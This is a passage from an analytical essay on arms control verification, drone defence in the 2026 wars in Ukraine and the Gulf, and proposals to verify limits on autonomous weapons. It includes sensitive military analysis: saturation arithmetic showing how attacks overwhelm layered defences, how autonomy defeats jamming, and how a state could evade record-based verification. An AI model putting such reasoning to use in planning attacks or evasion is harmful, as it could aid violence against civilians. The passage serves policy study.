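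Two historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In Iraq, inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to the security office that concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected his life, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. When Saddam obstructed the inspectors, American officials took it as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996.

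The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. Its later proposal confined the closest monitoring to one production plant, where a sensor at the exit could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing how the permitted one worked. Some cheating would still have been possible, but both sides thought they would catch enough of it.

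However, Coe and Vaynman chose these cases. The arms races they studied account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't mean that the trade-off caused all that spending. Some governments may simply have wanted to win. The reply is that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, by negotiation. This may be true of the governments in the model, but real governments also have to satisfy generals and arms manufacturers.

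A neutral body could also ease the trade-off by inspecting and reporting only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq had good reason not to after the CIA's infiltration. Better sensors would help too by reducing the need for inspectors, at least for weapons that can be recognised by their appearance.

### Vaynman and Volpe on dual-use technology

Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, but this dual use ruins some agreements and not others. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the outcome depends on how hard it is to tell the two uses apart and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need a closer look when the uses are hard to distinguish, and that look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread.

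They examined 24 technologies, from early firearms to cyber weapons, and sorted them roughly as follows.

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few obstacles to limits (long-range missiles since 1970) | Limits possible with outside monitoring or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Limits possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" with almost no limits (drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953) |

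Nuclear technology is a useful comparison for AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But reactors are separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so inspecting one reveals little about a state's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman's two studies differ on why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 while similar talks, known as SALT I, succeeded in 1972. Vaynman and Coe credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. By the 1970s the Soviet Union kept its nuclear missiles in silos and launched its spacecraft from large pads above ground, which made the two easier to tell apart. Both changes probably helped. Which one mattered more is relevant to newer weapons, because sharper images don't help if the military and civilian versions look the same at any resolution.

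Limits on drones would be hard to verify because a factory that makes them for farmers or film crews can also make them for an army. Inspecting the factory would expose trade secrets and show how many drones the country could build in a war. Random inspections would work poorly against thousands of small workshops, most of which might never appear on a list of sites to inspect. If a permitted drone differs from a banned one only in its software, a state may be able to break out of the treaty in the time it takes to install an update. Some proposals would therefore check records of human control over weapons instead of the weapons themselves.

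Biotechnology has the same two problems. Its breakout time may be short for any country with a capable industry, and one undeclared laboratory could be enough. The BWC is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they count it as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. Governments failed to agree on a verification protocol in 2001.

Their classification is less secure than it looks in the table. Chemicals are at least as common in the economy as biotechnology, and Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as niche tools within armed forces. Yet they group chemical technology with nuclear technology and put modern biotechnology in the dead zone. This may be justified, because microbes are harder to find and a small amount can multiply into a large one. But the CWC shows that inspections are possible even in a huge civilian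 industry if governments and companies can agree on how to protect trade secrets.

The table omits replicators because none exists. If building the first one took a large and unusual plant with few other uses, inspectors could monitor that plant much as they monitor uranium enrichment plants. If replicators grew out of ordinary manufacturing or biology, they would be in the dead zone from the start. Either way, other states would have to catch a violator before the machine worked, because replicators that doubled every day could spread beyond control while governments were still debating the evidence.

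Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. However, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a project to build superintelligence would be distinctive and isolated enough to verify.

A treaty can also limit what states do instead of what they own. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, points out that many of the new technologies cannot be counted or inspected, and suggests informal promises about their most dangerous uses. States might promise not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems, for example, and threaten to answer any violation in kind. This is deterrence by punishment, except that the states agree beforehand which acts are prohibited. Vaynman and Volpe also favour limits on behaviour, but acknowledge that a state can respond only after the damage is done. A country could perhaps accept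 this for a single drone strike, but much less easily for an epidemic.

### The Uppsala data

Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden studied when governments accept verification. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, they ranked 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how strong their oversight is. The strongest agreements let an independent body check what states report. Weaker ones rely on states to report on themselves, or only let states raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent have no oversight.

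Of the agreements with independent verification, 17 date from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year without verification, and President Trump said the idea sounded good but apparently never replied. There were no active negotiations on new limits in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

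The 40 percent figure describes what treaties provide for, which may differ from what governments can find out. The interwar naval treaties had no inspections because they didn't need any. The categories are also less precise than they sound. SALT is listed as an achievement of the age of independent inspection, but the superpowers checked it by satellite. Under the INF Treaty, they inspected each other.

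Wan and colleagues conclude that verification is possible when there is "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Later in the article, they attribute verification to adversaries' fear that cheating would go undetected and their lack of any other way to discover it. These explanations are in tension, because states that trust each other have less need of inspectors.

The Uppsala database can't be used to decide between these explanations. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, it covers agreements, the weapons and facilities they concern, their verification mechanisms and the links between them. It doesn't measure trust or fear, and because it records only agreements, it can't show whether the same political conditions were present when talks failed. It is better suited to questions about treaty design. In *Who Watches?*,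 Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used it to show that the best predictor of the type of inspection is whether a treaty has two parties or many.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a related study, has the same weakness. It scored the verification in 31 treaties from 0 to 100, using six features such as how far inspectors may go and whether a state can refuse them. The 1991 START I treaty scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, against 19 for the BWC. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. The study attributes the exceptions to political conditions and the highest scores to "political symmetry" between the parties, but none of the six features measures political conditions or symmetry. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came fourth with 49, although it was asymmetrical in that only Iran had to accept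 limits on its nuclear programme.

Other scholars doubt that trust is necessary. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman describes the INF Treaty as an agreement made at the height of tension. She argues that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make its rival willing to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive inspections. An article in War on the Rocks also holds that arms control is possible even in tense times. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that Cold War negotiators were driven by a fear of catastrophe that is missing today.

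The many treaties of the 1990s fit several of these accounts, because the end of the Cold War changed trust, fear and governments at once. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers would have to compare successful talks with failed ones, as Coe and Vaynman did with SALT I and the missile freeze of 1964.

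## Defence and deterrence against autonomous drones

Inspectors would struggle to count drones, so for now people depend on defences to stop them and the threat of retaliation to deter their use. There is plenty of recent evidence about the defences, because Russia and Iran launched many thousands of long-range drones in 2026. Most were Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia also builds. A Shahed normally flies a fixed route to a target that a person chose, so it isn't fully autonomous. A defence that copes with Shaheds may do worse against drones that choose their own routes or targets.

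### The layers of defence

Defenders use several layers, because each misses some drones that another may stop.

Defenders first have to detect the drone. Radar picks up large aircraft easily, but drones fly low and can change course. Jean Loup Samaan, a researcher quoted in Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026), gave this as a reason Gulf states found drones harder to stop than missiles. The smallest drones are also hard to tell from birds. Defenders therefore add cameras, microphones and software that combines their readings with the radar's. They still misidentify aircraft. In March 2026, air defences in Kuwait mistook three American F-15E fighters for enemy aircraft and shot them down, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*.

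A jammer drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or the satellite signals the drone uses to find its position. It uses no ammunition and can affect many drones at once. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, considers jamming the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine.

Jamming works only on a drone that depends on an outside signal. A piloted drone sends pictures to its pilot and relies on the instructions it gets back, so it is usually lost without the link. An autonomous drone processes the pictures on board and has no such link to jam, though jamming may still disrupt its navigation if it uses satellites. It is also harder to find, because many detectors work by picking up the radio signals between drone and pilot. Armies already face a similar problem with drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable.

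Defenders use guns, missiles and interceptor drones to destroy whatever is left. Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range, so a country needs many of them. Missiles reach much further but are expensive and slow to replace. Interceptor drones are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but they need trained crews, good tracking and enough speed to catch the target. Ukraine also relies on fighter aircraft. Its F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet-powered drones it shoots down, but they are short of missiles (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

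Directed-energy weapons use lasers or microwaves, and each shot costs little more than the electricity it uses. A laser has to stay on one drone for several seconds, and fog weakens it. A microwave weapon can disable several drones at once, but only at short range, and Choussat points out that buildings shield drones from it.

Nets, fences and shelters are the last layer of defence. They need no warning and no operator, and they work the same way whether a person or a computer is flying the drone. However, they protect only what someone has already covered, and a net can tear.

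### The arithmetic of saturation

Suppose 500 drones attack. Jamming stops 70 percent of them, leaving 150. Interceptors stop 60 percent of those, leaving 60, and guns stop half of the rest, leaving 30. Together, the three defences stop 94 percent of the drones.

Now suppose the defence can engage only 300 drones before the attack ends. Of those 300, 18 get through, as do the 200 that the defence never engages.

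| Case | Get through the layers | Never engaged | Total arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence can engage all 500 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Defence can engage only 300 | 18 | 200 | 218 |
| Defence can engage all 500, but jamming has no effect | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Defence can engage only 300, and jamming has no effect | 60 | 200 | 260 |

Once an attack exceeds the defence's capacity, adding weapons helps much more than improving them. If the guns in the second row stopped 90 percent instead of 50, about 14 fewer drones would arrive. If the defence could engage another 100 drones, 94 fewer would arrive. An attacker who sends another 100 drones gets six more hits if the defence has the capacity to engage them, and a hundred more if it does not.

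Autonomy raises the number of hits from 30 to 100 when the defence can engage every drone. The real effect could be larger, because the example assumes that the layers fail independently. A drone that sends no radio signals may escape both the jammers and some of the detectors that the gun crews rely on.

CSIS interpreted Iran's attacks as an opening wave to overwhelm the Gulf's defences, followed by a slower campaign to wear them down. It counted 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March 2026, then a combined 190 to 392 on most days of the following week.

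### What it costs to stop a drone

The air-power specialist Kelly Grieco estimates in Middle East Eye that a Shahed drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million, 80 to 200 times as much. If the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had used one Patriot missile for each of the 1,342 drones it had shot down by 8 March, the missiles would have cost about $5.4 billion. The 1,422 drones that Iran had sent against it would have cost between $28 million and $71 million.

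Interceptor drones can cost a defender less than the drones they destroy. CSIS estimates that Ukrainian interceptors cost $2,000 to $4,000 each, and Ukrainian officials report that they succeed more than 60 percent of the time. At 60 percent, a defender needs an average of 1.67 interceptors for each drone it destroys, at a cost of $3,300 to $6,700, which is well below the price of a Shahed. Garfinkel and Dafoe had thought it plausible that defensive drones could outperform missiles, and they already do so on cost.

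The advantage disappears against the smallest drones. Choussat gives $500 as the price of a simple attack drone at the front, so destroying one with the same interceptors at the same success rate would cost roughly 7 to 13 times what the attacker paid. That can still be worthwhile, because the truck or power station the drone would have hit may be worth more than the interceptors. But the defender can't keep it up for long against an enemy that has as much money and can build drones as fast as it likes.

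A country can run out of missiles before it runs out of money. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reported in August that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had drained stocks, and that some European countries were keeping missiles they might need themselves. A Patriot missile fired at a drone cannot be used against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone cannot catch. Between September and November, Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

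### Results in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine's defences improved, fell behind and improved again within a year. The overall interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). Interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, and Russia then launched fewer for a time. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), Russia was already preparing a faster, jet-powered Shahed in response. It launched about 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July.

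In September Russia launched 2,730 jet Shaheds, and Ukraine stopped only about 55 percent. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the rate had reached 77 percent by the last week of November, compared with 91 percent for other types of drone. On 6 December the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate for jet Shaheds at 80 percent or more and said that even the remaining 20 percent was "a bloody awful situation for us".

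A higher interception rate doesn't always mean many fewer hits. In September about 1,230 jet-powered drones escaped interception, or 41 a day. In the November week, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), so 255 escaped, or 36 a day. Russia was launching about three-quarters more of them each day, which offset most of the improvement in the rate. One week may not be typical, and all these numbers come from the Ukrainian authorities, who have reasons to report success. The 91 percent rate for other types also includes decoys.

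The UAE reported stopping 94 percent of the drones that Iran sent between 1 and 8 March 2026. Asianet Newsable gave lower rates for Qatar (72 percent) and Bahrain (71 percent), but warned that the quality of the data varies by country. By June the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026).

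These rates do not show how much damage the rest did. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that Iranian air attacks had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at American military sites in the region. The count includes damage from missiles as well as drones. Some of the equipment was for radar and air defence, so these hits probably made later attacks easier.

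It was also unclear how long the Gulf states could keep this up. Three days into the war, Dent, Eisenstadt and colleagues (2026) praised the results in *War Comes to the Gulf* but asked whether they were sustainable. The UAE stopped publishing its interception totals about a week later. Andreas Krieg of King's College London told Breaking Defense that the Gulf states seemed to be rationing missiles to save them for ballistic threats.

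Dependence on foreign technology is another weakness in Ukraine's defence. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) reported in October that restrictions on American satellite services had exposed how much Ukraine needs those services. A small state with excellent interceptors may still be unable to use them well if another government or a company cuts off its communications.

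### Western counter-drone programmes

Western governments have begun to organise for drone warfare. In August 2025 the US Defense Department created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to bring its counter-drone work together. Two months later the European Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, with a first capability due by the end of 2026 and the whole system by the end of 2027. Britain plans to put its DragonFire laser on warships from 2027, and its government estimates that each shot costs about £10. None of these efforts has yet been tested by attacks like those on Ukraine or the UAE.

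CSIS advises the United States to start with large numbers of cheap interceptor drones and keep expensive missiles for harder targets. Ukraine reported delivering almost 950 interceptors a day to its forces in December 2025. CSIS says interceptors are of little use without trained units, shared sensor data and frequent updates, so buying Ukraine's drones alone would not reproduce its results. Gulf states are now working with Ukraine on these systems, according to The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership*.

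Shelter gets less attention. In *Why the Gulf States Need More Fences than F-35s*, Roberts and Anderson (2026) discuss the case for spending less on sophisticated aircraft and more on layered defence. The US Air Force has the same gap. In October, Trevithick (2026) wrote in *Glaring Lack Of Investment In Aircraft Shelters Highlighted By B-1B's Sudden Retreat* that it still leaves valuable aircraft in the open and that it may take a disaster to change this, although the Air Force had already seen one happen to Russia.

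### The June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian bomber bases, as far away as Siberia, with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks nearby. An attack on a fifth base failed before it began. The service said it had planned the operation for 18 months and used 117 drones. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) concluded from satellite images and video that the raid destroyed twelve aircraft, eleven of them bombers, damaged two more and possibly damaged another eight. Reuters' *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed* reported that American officials similarly estimated around ten destroyed and up to 20 hit, while Ukraine had claimed 41.

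Because these drones were launched from inside Russia, their flight was too short to give the warning that distance normally provides. A Shahed, by contrast, may spend hours crossing defended territory. Jamming would not have stopped all of the drones either. The security service said that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, although people had chosen the targets.

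Solid shelters might have saved some of the aircraft, and Russia had had time to build them. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) recounts that Russia's military leaders started talking about shelters in 2022, after earlier drone attacks. A few days before the raid, the defence minister was looking at a model of a fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. Starchak blames the delay mainly on an old assumption that fear of a nuclear response would keep anyone from attacking nuclear bombers, which meant that Russia trusted deterrence by punishment and neglected defence.

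Some commentators blamed arms control for exposing Russia's nuclear bombers to Ukraine's drone attack. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) stated that New START obliged Russia to keep the bombers where satellites could see them. Asianet Newsable reported that Michael Flynn, a former US national security adviser, made the same claim.

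The claim is wrong. Article X of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* forbids concealment that impedes verification, but it exempts "the use of environmental shelters for strategic offensive arms". The arms control expert Pavel Podvig explained in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) that these shelters include hangars, and that a country has to display a bomber in the open only when it wants to declare it eliminated. The United States kept its B-2 bombers in hangars under the treaty.

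Starchak interprets the exemption more narrowly, as covering protection from the weather as long as the other side can still count the aircraft. On this reading, a heavily fortified shelter might have caused a dispute, but the treaty still didn't require Russia to leave its bombers on the tarmac. The treaty also didn't cover four of the eleven bombers Russia lost, because they were Tu-22M3s, which are not on its list of heavy bombers.

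### Choussat on cities and small states

Choussat argues that nobody can protect a whole city against large numbers of small autonomous drones. A city is much harder to protect than the few airfields Russia had to defend. Jamming will stop working as drones become autonomous. Interceptors often lack a clear line of fire between buildings and may hit the people they are meant to protect. Nets and microwave weapons work in particular places, but defenders have to install them beforehand, which lets an attacker study them and plan around the gaps. Choussat expects cheap swarms to become available to everyone eventually, perhaps in five, ten or fifteen years.

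The evidence supports Choussat on coverage. The UAE intercepted 94 percent of the drones attacking it, but 80 still got through in eight days, even though the country is small and rich and the drones were much larger than the ones Choussat has in mind. No published interception rate shows how well a city could defend itself against thousands of small autonomous drones, because nobody has attacked a city that way.

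His conclusion that defences may be inadequate is less certain, because a defence that doesn't cover everything can still save most people. Breaking Defense reported six deaths in the UAE in the first two weeks of a campaign that included about 1,500 drones and nearly 300 missiles. This is only slightly reassuring, since Iran was trying to disrupt the economy and hit military bases more than to kill as many civilians as possible. Defenders can also adapt quickly. Ukraine raised the share of jet-powered drones it stopped from 55 to 80 percent in about three months, although by then Russia had spent the summer exploiting the gap.

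Choussat also argues that such swarms would appeal more to weaker states than to great powers, which already have nuclear weapons and would gain little. A weaker state without nuclear weapons might see a swarm as a way to threaten a stronger enemy's cities. He considers swarms a better deterrent than chemical weapons, which cause terror but limited destruction and so invite severe retaliation, or biological weapons, which can spread back to the country that uses them. If he is right, many small states will be tempted to build swarms, and their neighbours will feel less safe.

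Iran is the nearest thing to a test of whether drones deter attack. It was known to have a large stock of them, and the United States and Israel still attacked it in February 2026. But i24NEWS's *Adapting to drone warfare* (2026) reports that the danger to troops within drone range was one of the main reasons people gave for why the United States did not launch a ground invasion. The drones may therefore have helped to deter an invasion without deterring the air attack. Deterring an invasion by making it too dangerous for the troops is closer to denial than to the threat against cities that Choussat describes.

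That threat is also hard to make credible. A small state that used a swarm to kill thousands of civilians in a nuclear-armed country could expect a devastating response, much as it could after a chemical attack. It might still make the threat if it thought it was about to be destroyed. A swarm therefore has some value as a last resort but very little in an ordinary dispute. It would also have to survive a first strike, which is easier for drones kept in many small stores than for bombers at an airfield.

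### Whom retaliation can deter

The threat of retaliation is weaker against a country already at war. Iran and Ukraine were both under attack when they launched the drones described here. Putin told President Trump after the June raid that Russia would have to respond, but Russia had been bombing Ukrainian cities for more than three years, so the threat of more bombing added little. Starchak concludes that attacks of this kind in a local conventional war will not provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons. Ukraine still seems to have been careful. Podvig noted that it apparently struck only the types of bomber Russia was using against it.

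The Gulf states had more left to threaten, because they had not joined the attack on Iran. In Breaking Defense's *‘Nightmare scenario’ for GCC countries, region as Iran unloads drones and missiles* (2026), a defence expert expected them to join counter-attacks eventually if the Iranian strikes continued. The strikes were still going on in June. In the attacker's inequality, retaliation deters only through the harm it adds, and perhaps Iran doubted that the Gulf states would fight, or thought that their entry would add little harm when it was already at war with the United States and Israel.

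Smuggled drones also weaken the threat of retaliation, because a launch site inside the victim's own country does not identify the attacker. Ukraine claimed the June raid, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. Starchak asks how a government would identify the organiser of an attack that nobody claimed. Investigators could trace vehicles, payments and people, but this might take months, and a government under pressure to retaliate might accuse the wrong country.

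Wreckage can also be misleading about who launched a drone. CSIS describes debris in the UAE with serial markings that pointed to a factory in Izhevsk, Russia, although the drone was apparently part of Iran's campaign. If there had been no war, the markings would have identified the manufacturer but not who launched the drone. Cheap drones pass easily between allies, and from states to armed groups, so this problem will probably become more common.

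Brookings (2021) recommended countering armed groups, which are harder to punish than states, with better defences, better forensics, and manufacturer software that restricts where drones can fly. Such software may stop an amateur who buys a drone in a shop, but it is unlikely to stop a group that gets its drones from a state, because the state can remove the software first.

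## Whether limits on autonomous weapons could be verified

Software also makes a treaty on autonomous weapons hard to verify, because it may be the only difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one. An inspector could count every drone in an army's depots without learning how many could attack on their own. The inspector would learn more by reading the software, but armies would be unlikely to allow this, and could change the software as soon as the inspector left.

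According to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons, because bomb bays, guns and missile mountings are visible from outside. But about 40 countries own armed drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

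In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the American physicist Mark Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann accepted that nobody can prove a drone is unable to attack by itself. They suggested that states should instead prove that a person ordered each attack.

### Following one attack through the scheme

Suppose a pilot at a control station sees a truck through a drone's camera and orders the drone to fire a missile at it. The station records what the pilot saw, the commands the pilot gave, a video of the pilot's hands on the controls, and the identities of the pilot and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record.

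A device at the station then computes a *hash* of the record, a short code that serves as its fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a *glass box* because its design would be public. It stores the hash with the time of the command, and together these identify the attack.

A second glass box on the drone records when the missile launches and stores a hash of the drone's own data. It also receives the station's identifier by radio, which shows that the drone was in contact with the station. If the command came before the launch, it could have caused it.

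Inspectors from an international organisation collect the identifiers on regular visits and check that the boxes work. In Altmann's 2024 version, inspectors can also download the identifiers over a secure link. An enemy who stole the identifiers would learn nothing useful from them.

Some months later, probably within a year or so, the organisation asks the army for the full record. It may have chosen this attack at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm with more independent groups than the available pilots could control. The inspectors recompute the hash. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the box sealed it, and they can examine whether a person chose the truck.

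Altmann would add more familiar measures. States would exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, much as European countries have done with tanks, and would have to admit observers to exercises and inspectors to bases. The organisation could also interview witnesses and search the internet for signs of cheating.

### Ways round the records

The scheme checks only the attacks that a state records. A state could leave the boxes off some of its drones, and random checks of deposited records would never find those drones' attacks, just as inspectors who visit only declared sites never find a secret one. To detect such an attack, someone would have to notice it and discover that no identifier matched it. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, which would help if inspectors recovered an unregistered one.

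Wreckage could provide further evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that Russia and Ukraine lose drones in enormous numbers and that investigators can examine what is left. If a drone had no means of receiving commands, it probably operated autonomously. Kallenborn thinks a drone without a specialised AI chip probably did not operate autonomously. These tests would leave many cases unresolved. For example, the Ukrainian drones that let a person pick the target and then fly the last stretch themselves need both a radio link and a processor that can recognise the target. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large group of drones following programmed routes can look like an autonomous swarm. Kallenborn expects such checks to deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but not all of them.

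Drones that explode on their target are a bigger problem for the scheme than Altmann's account suggests. The box on such a drone is destroyed with it, so he proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack and that the station compute both hashes. But the second record would then not be an independent check, because the same army would control both records. Altmann says more work is needed on how to handle these weapons. Since small exploding drones account for much of the killing in Ukraine, the scheme would need to handle them well from the start.

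Jamming causes a similar difficulty. If it cuts the link before the identifier arrives, the drone's box can't show that a person was in contact with it, and a lawful attack may look like a violation. An army could reasonably argue that it should be allowed to finish an attack a pilot had already ordered, but this would also give a cheat an excuse for every missing identifier.

Altmann expects the extra cost of verification to be negligible next to the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone that fires missiles and returns to base, but less so for the $500 drones that armies use up by the thousand, because each would need its own tamper-proof box.

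Even a genuine record may show an operator who had little real control. A pilot who glances for a second at each target the software suggests, and approves them all, still appears on the video with a hand on the button. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator could simply say "Go" to the only group of targets on the screen. Under their proposed standard, the commander would need enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator might also have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it.

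Inspectors could check some of this from the records, for instance by measuring how long operators looked before they fired. Suppose an army deposits a thousand records a day and inspectors examine 500 chosen at random from the whole year. If the operator had no real say in one attack in a hundred, the inspectors would have a 99 percent chance of picking at least one such attack. If it was one in a thousand, the chance would be 39 percent. They would then have to persuade others that an operator who took two seconds to decide had no real say, and that would depend on how strictly the treaty defined control.

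The inspectors also need the army to hand over the records. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a state would want to, because the records would clear it of false accusations and encourage others to comply. The delay is meant to make the records useless to an enemy, but a year may not be long enough in a war like the one in Ukraine, now in its fifth year, since old video could still show how an army finds its targets. Altmann lists whether states would release their records as an unknown. A refusal would look bad, but Iraq's treatment of inspectors showed that a government can hide things for reasons other than cheating.

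Checking after the event also does not lengthen the breakout time, which Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged could be very short. But they argued that the most powerful autonomous weapons would need long development and large tests, which a state would find hard to hide. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2013, because an army can openly develop much of the same software for drones whose targets people choose, and improve it in combat. Large coordinated swarms may still need tests that satellites or spies would notice.

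Replying to sceptics in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014), together with Altmann, argued that the verification scheme need not catch every violation. They thought a state would see more risk than benefit in cheating if it feared an inquiry into any suspicious attack. That depends on what happens after the inquiry, and on whether the state expects the war to be over by then.

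These measures would not cover private groups, which would not install glass boxes. Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have already built paintball turrets that aim and fire by themselves. A treaty could require its members to outlaw such weapons at home, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, but police would have to enforce the law without sealed records.

### What armies would give up

Some limits on weapons have lasted without any inspections. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of limits on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. A treaty can therefore be useful without perfect verification, though this depends partly on how much states want the weapon.

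*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) studies attempts at arms control since ancient times and proposes criteria for when it succeeds, meaning that states actually hold back. Limits are desirable when a weapon's military value, the most important factor, is low compared with how horrible people think the weapon is. A weapon may seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it can't be aimed only at soldiers, or because it upsets the political order or makes war more likely.

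Limits also have to be feasible. States must know exactly what is forbidden, be able to obey the rule in a real war and have some way to tell whether others are obeying it. It helps if only a few states have to agree. Early in the twentieth century, governments tried to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities. They held back at first, but the rules proved impractical in war and the restraint collapsed. The rule "no gas" was easier to follow because everybody understood it.

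Drones that hunt people on their own are a hard case under these criteria. Their military value is probably high, but lower than casualty figures for drones in general suggest, because those figures include piloted drones, which a treaty would still allow. A treaty might also allow software to complete an attack that a person had ordered, which already defeats much of the jamming. Armies would give up drones that find and attack soldiers without a pilot choosing each target. Such drones would save pilots and time, but nobody yet knows how much they would add on a battlefield.

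Autonomous weapons horrify people mostly because a program chooses the victim, since the wound is the same as if a person had chosen. Public opinion seems to favour limits. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, mentions a survey in which 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, published the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

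A rule that no machine may choose to kill a person would be as simple to state as "no gas", but harder to apply, because a drone that attacks trucks also kills their drivers. Because drones are cheap, many countries would have to join. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than international disapproval does. This fear may be the best hope for a rule against drones that hunt people, since each side's soldiers would benefit from the other side's restraint. But an army that is short of soldiers and has better software might prefer no rule at all.

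Armies would give up less under narrower limits. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt human-supervised defensive systems that have to react faster than a person can, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. That exemption could cover many interceptor drones, so a country could join without weakening its defences. States could also allow autonomous attacks only within a fixed area and for a limited time. Wreckage found far outside the area would be evidence of a violation, or at least of a malfunction. For this to work, the attacker would have to commit to the limits beforehand, perhaps by depositing a hash of its orders with the treaty organisation.

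Altmann argued in 2024 that a ban was still possible because armies didn't yet depend on autonomous weapons, but that this might change within a few years. Scharre and Lamberth's review of earlier research supports his concern, since it found that weapons tend to be hard to regulate once armies have widely adopted them.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts met for ten days a year over three years.

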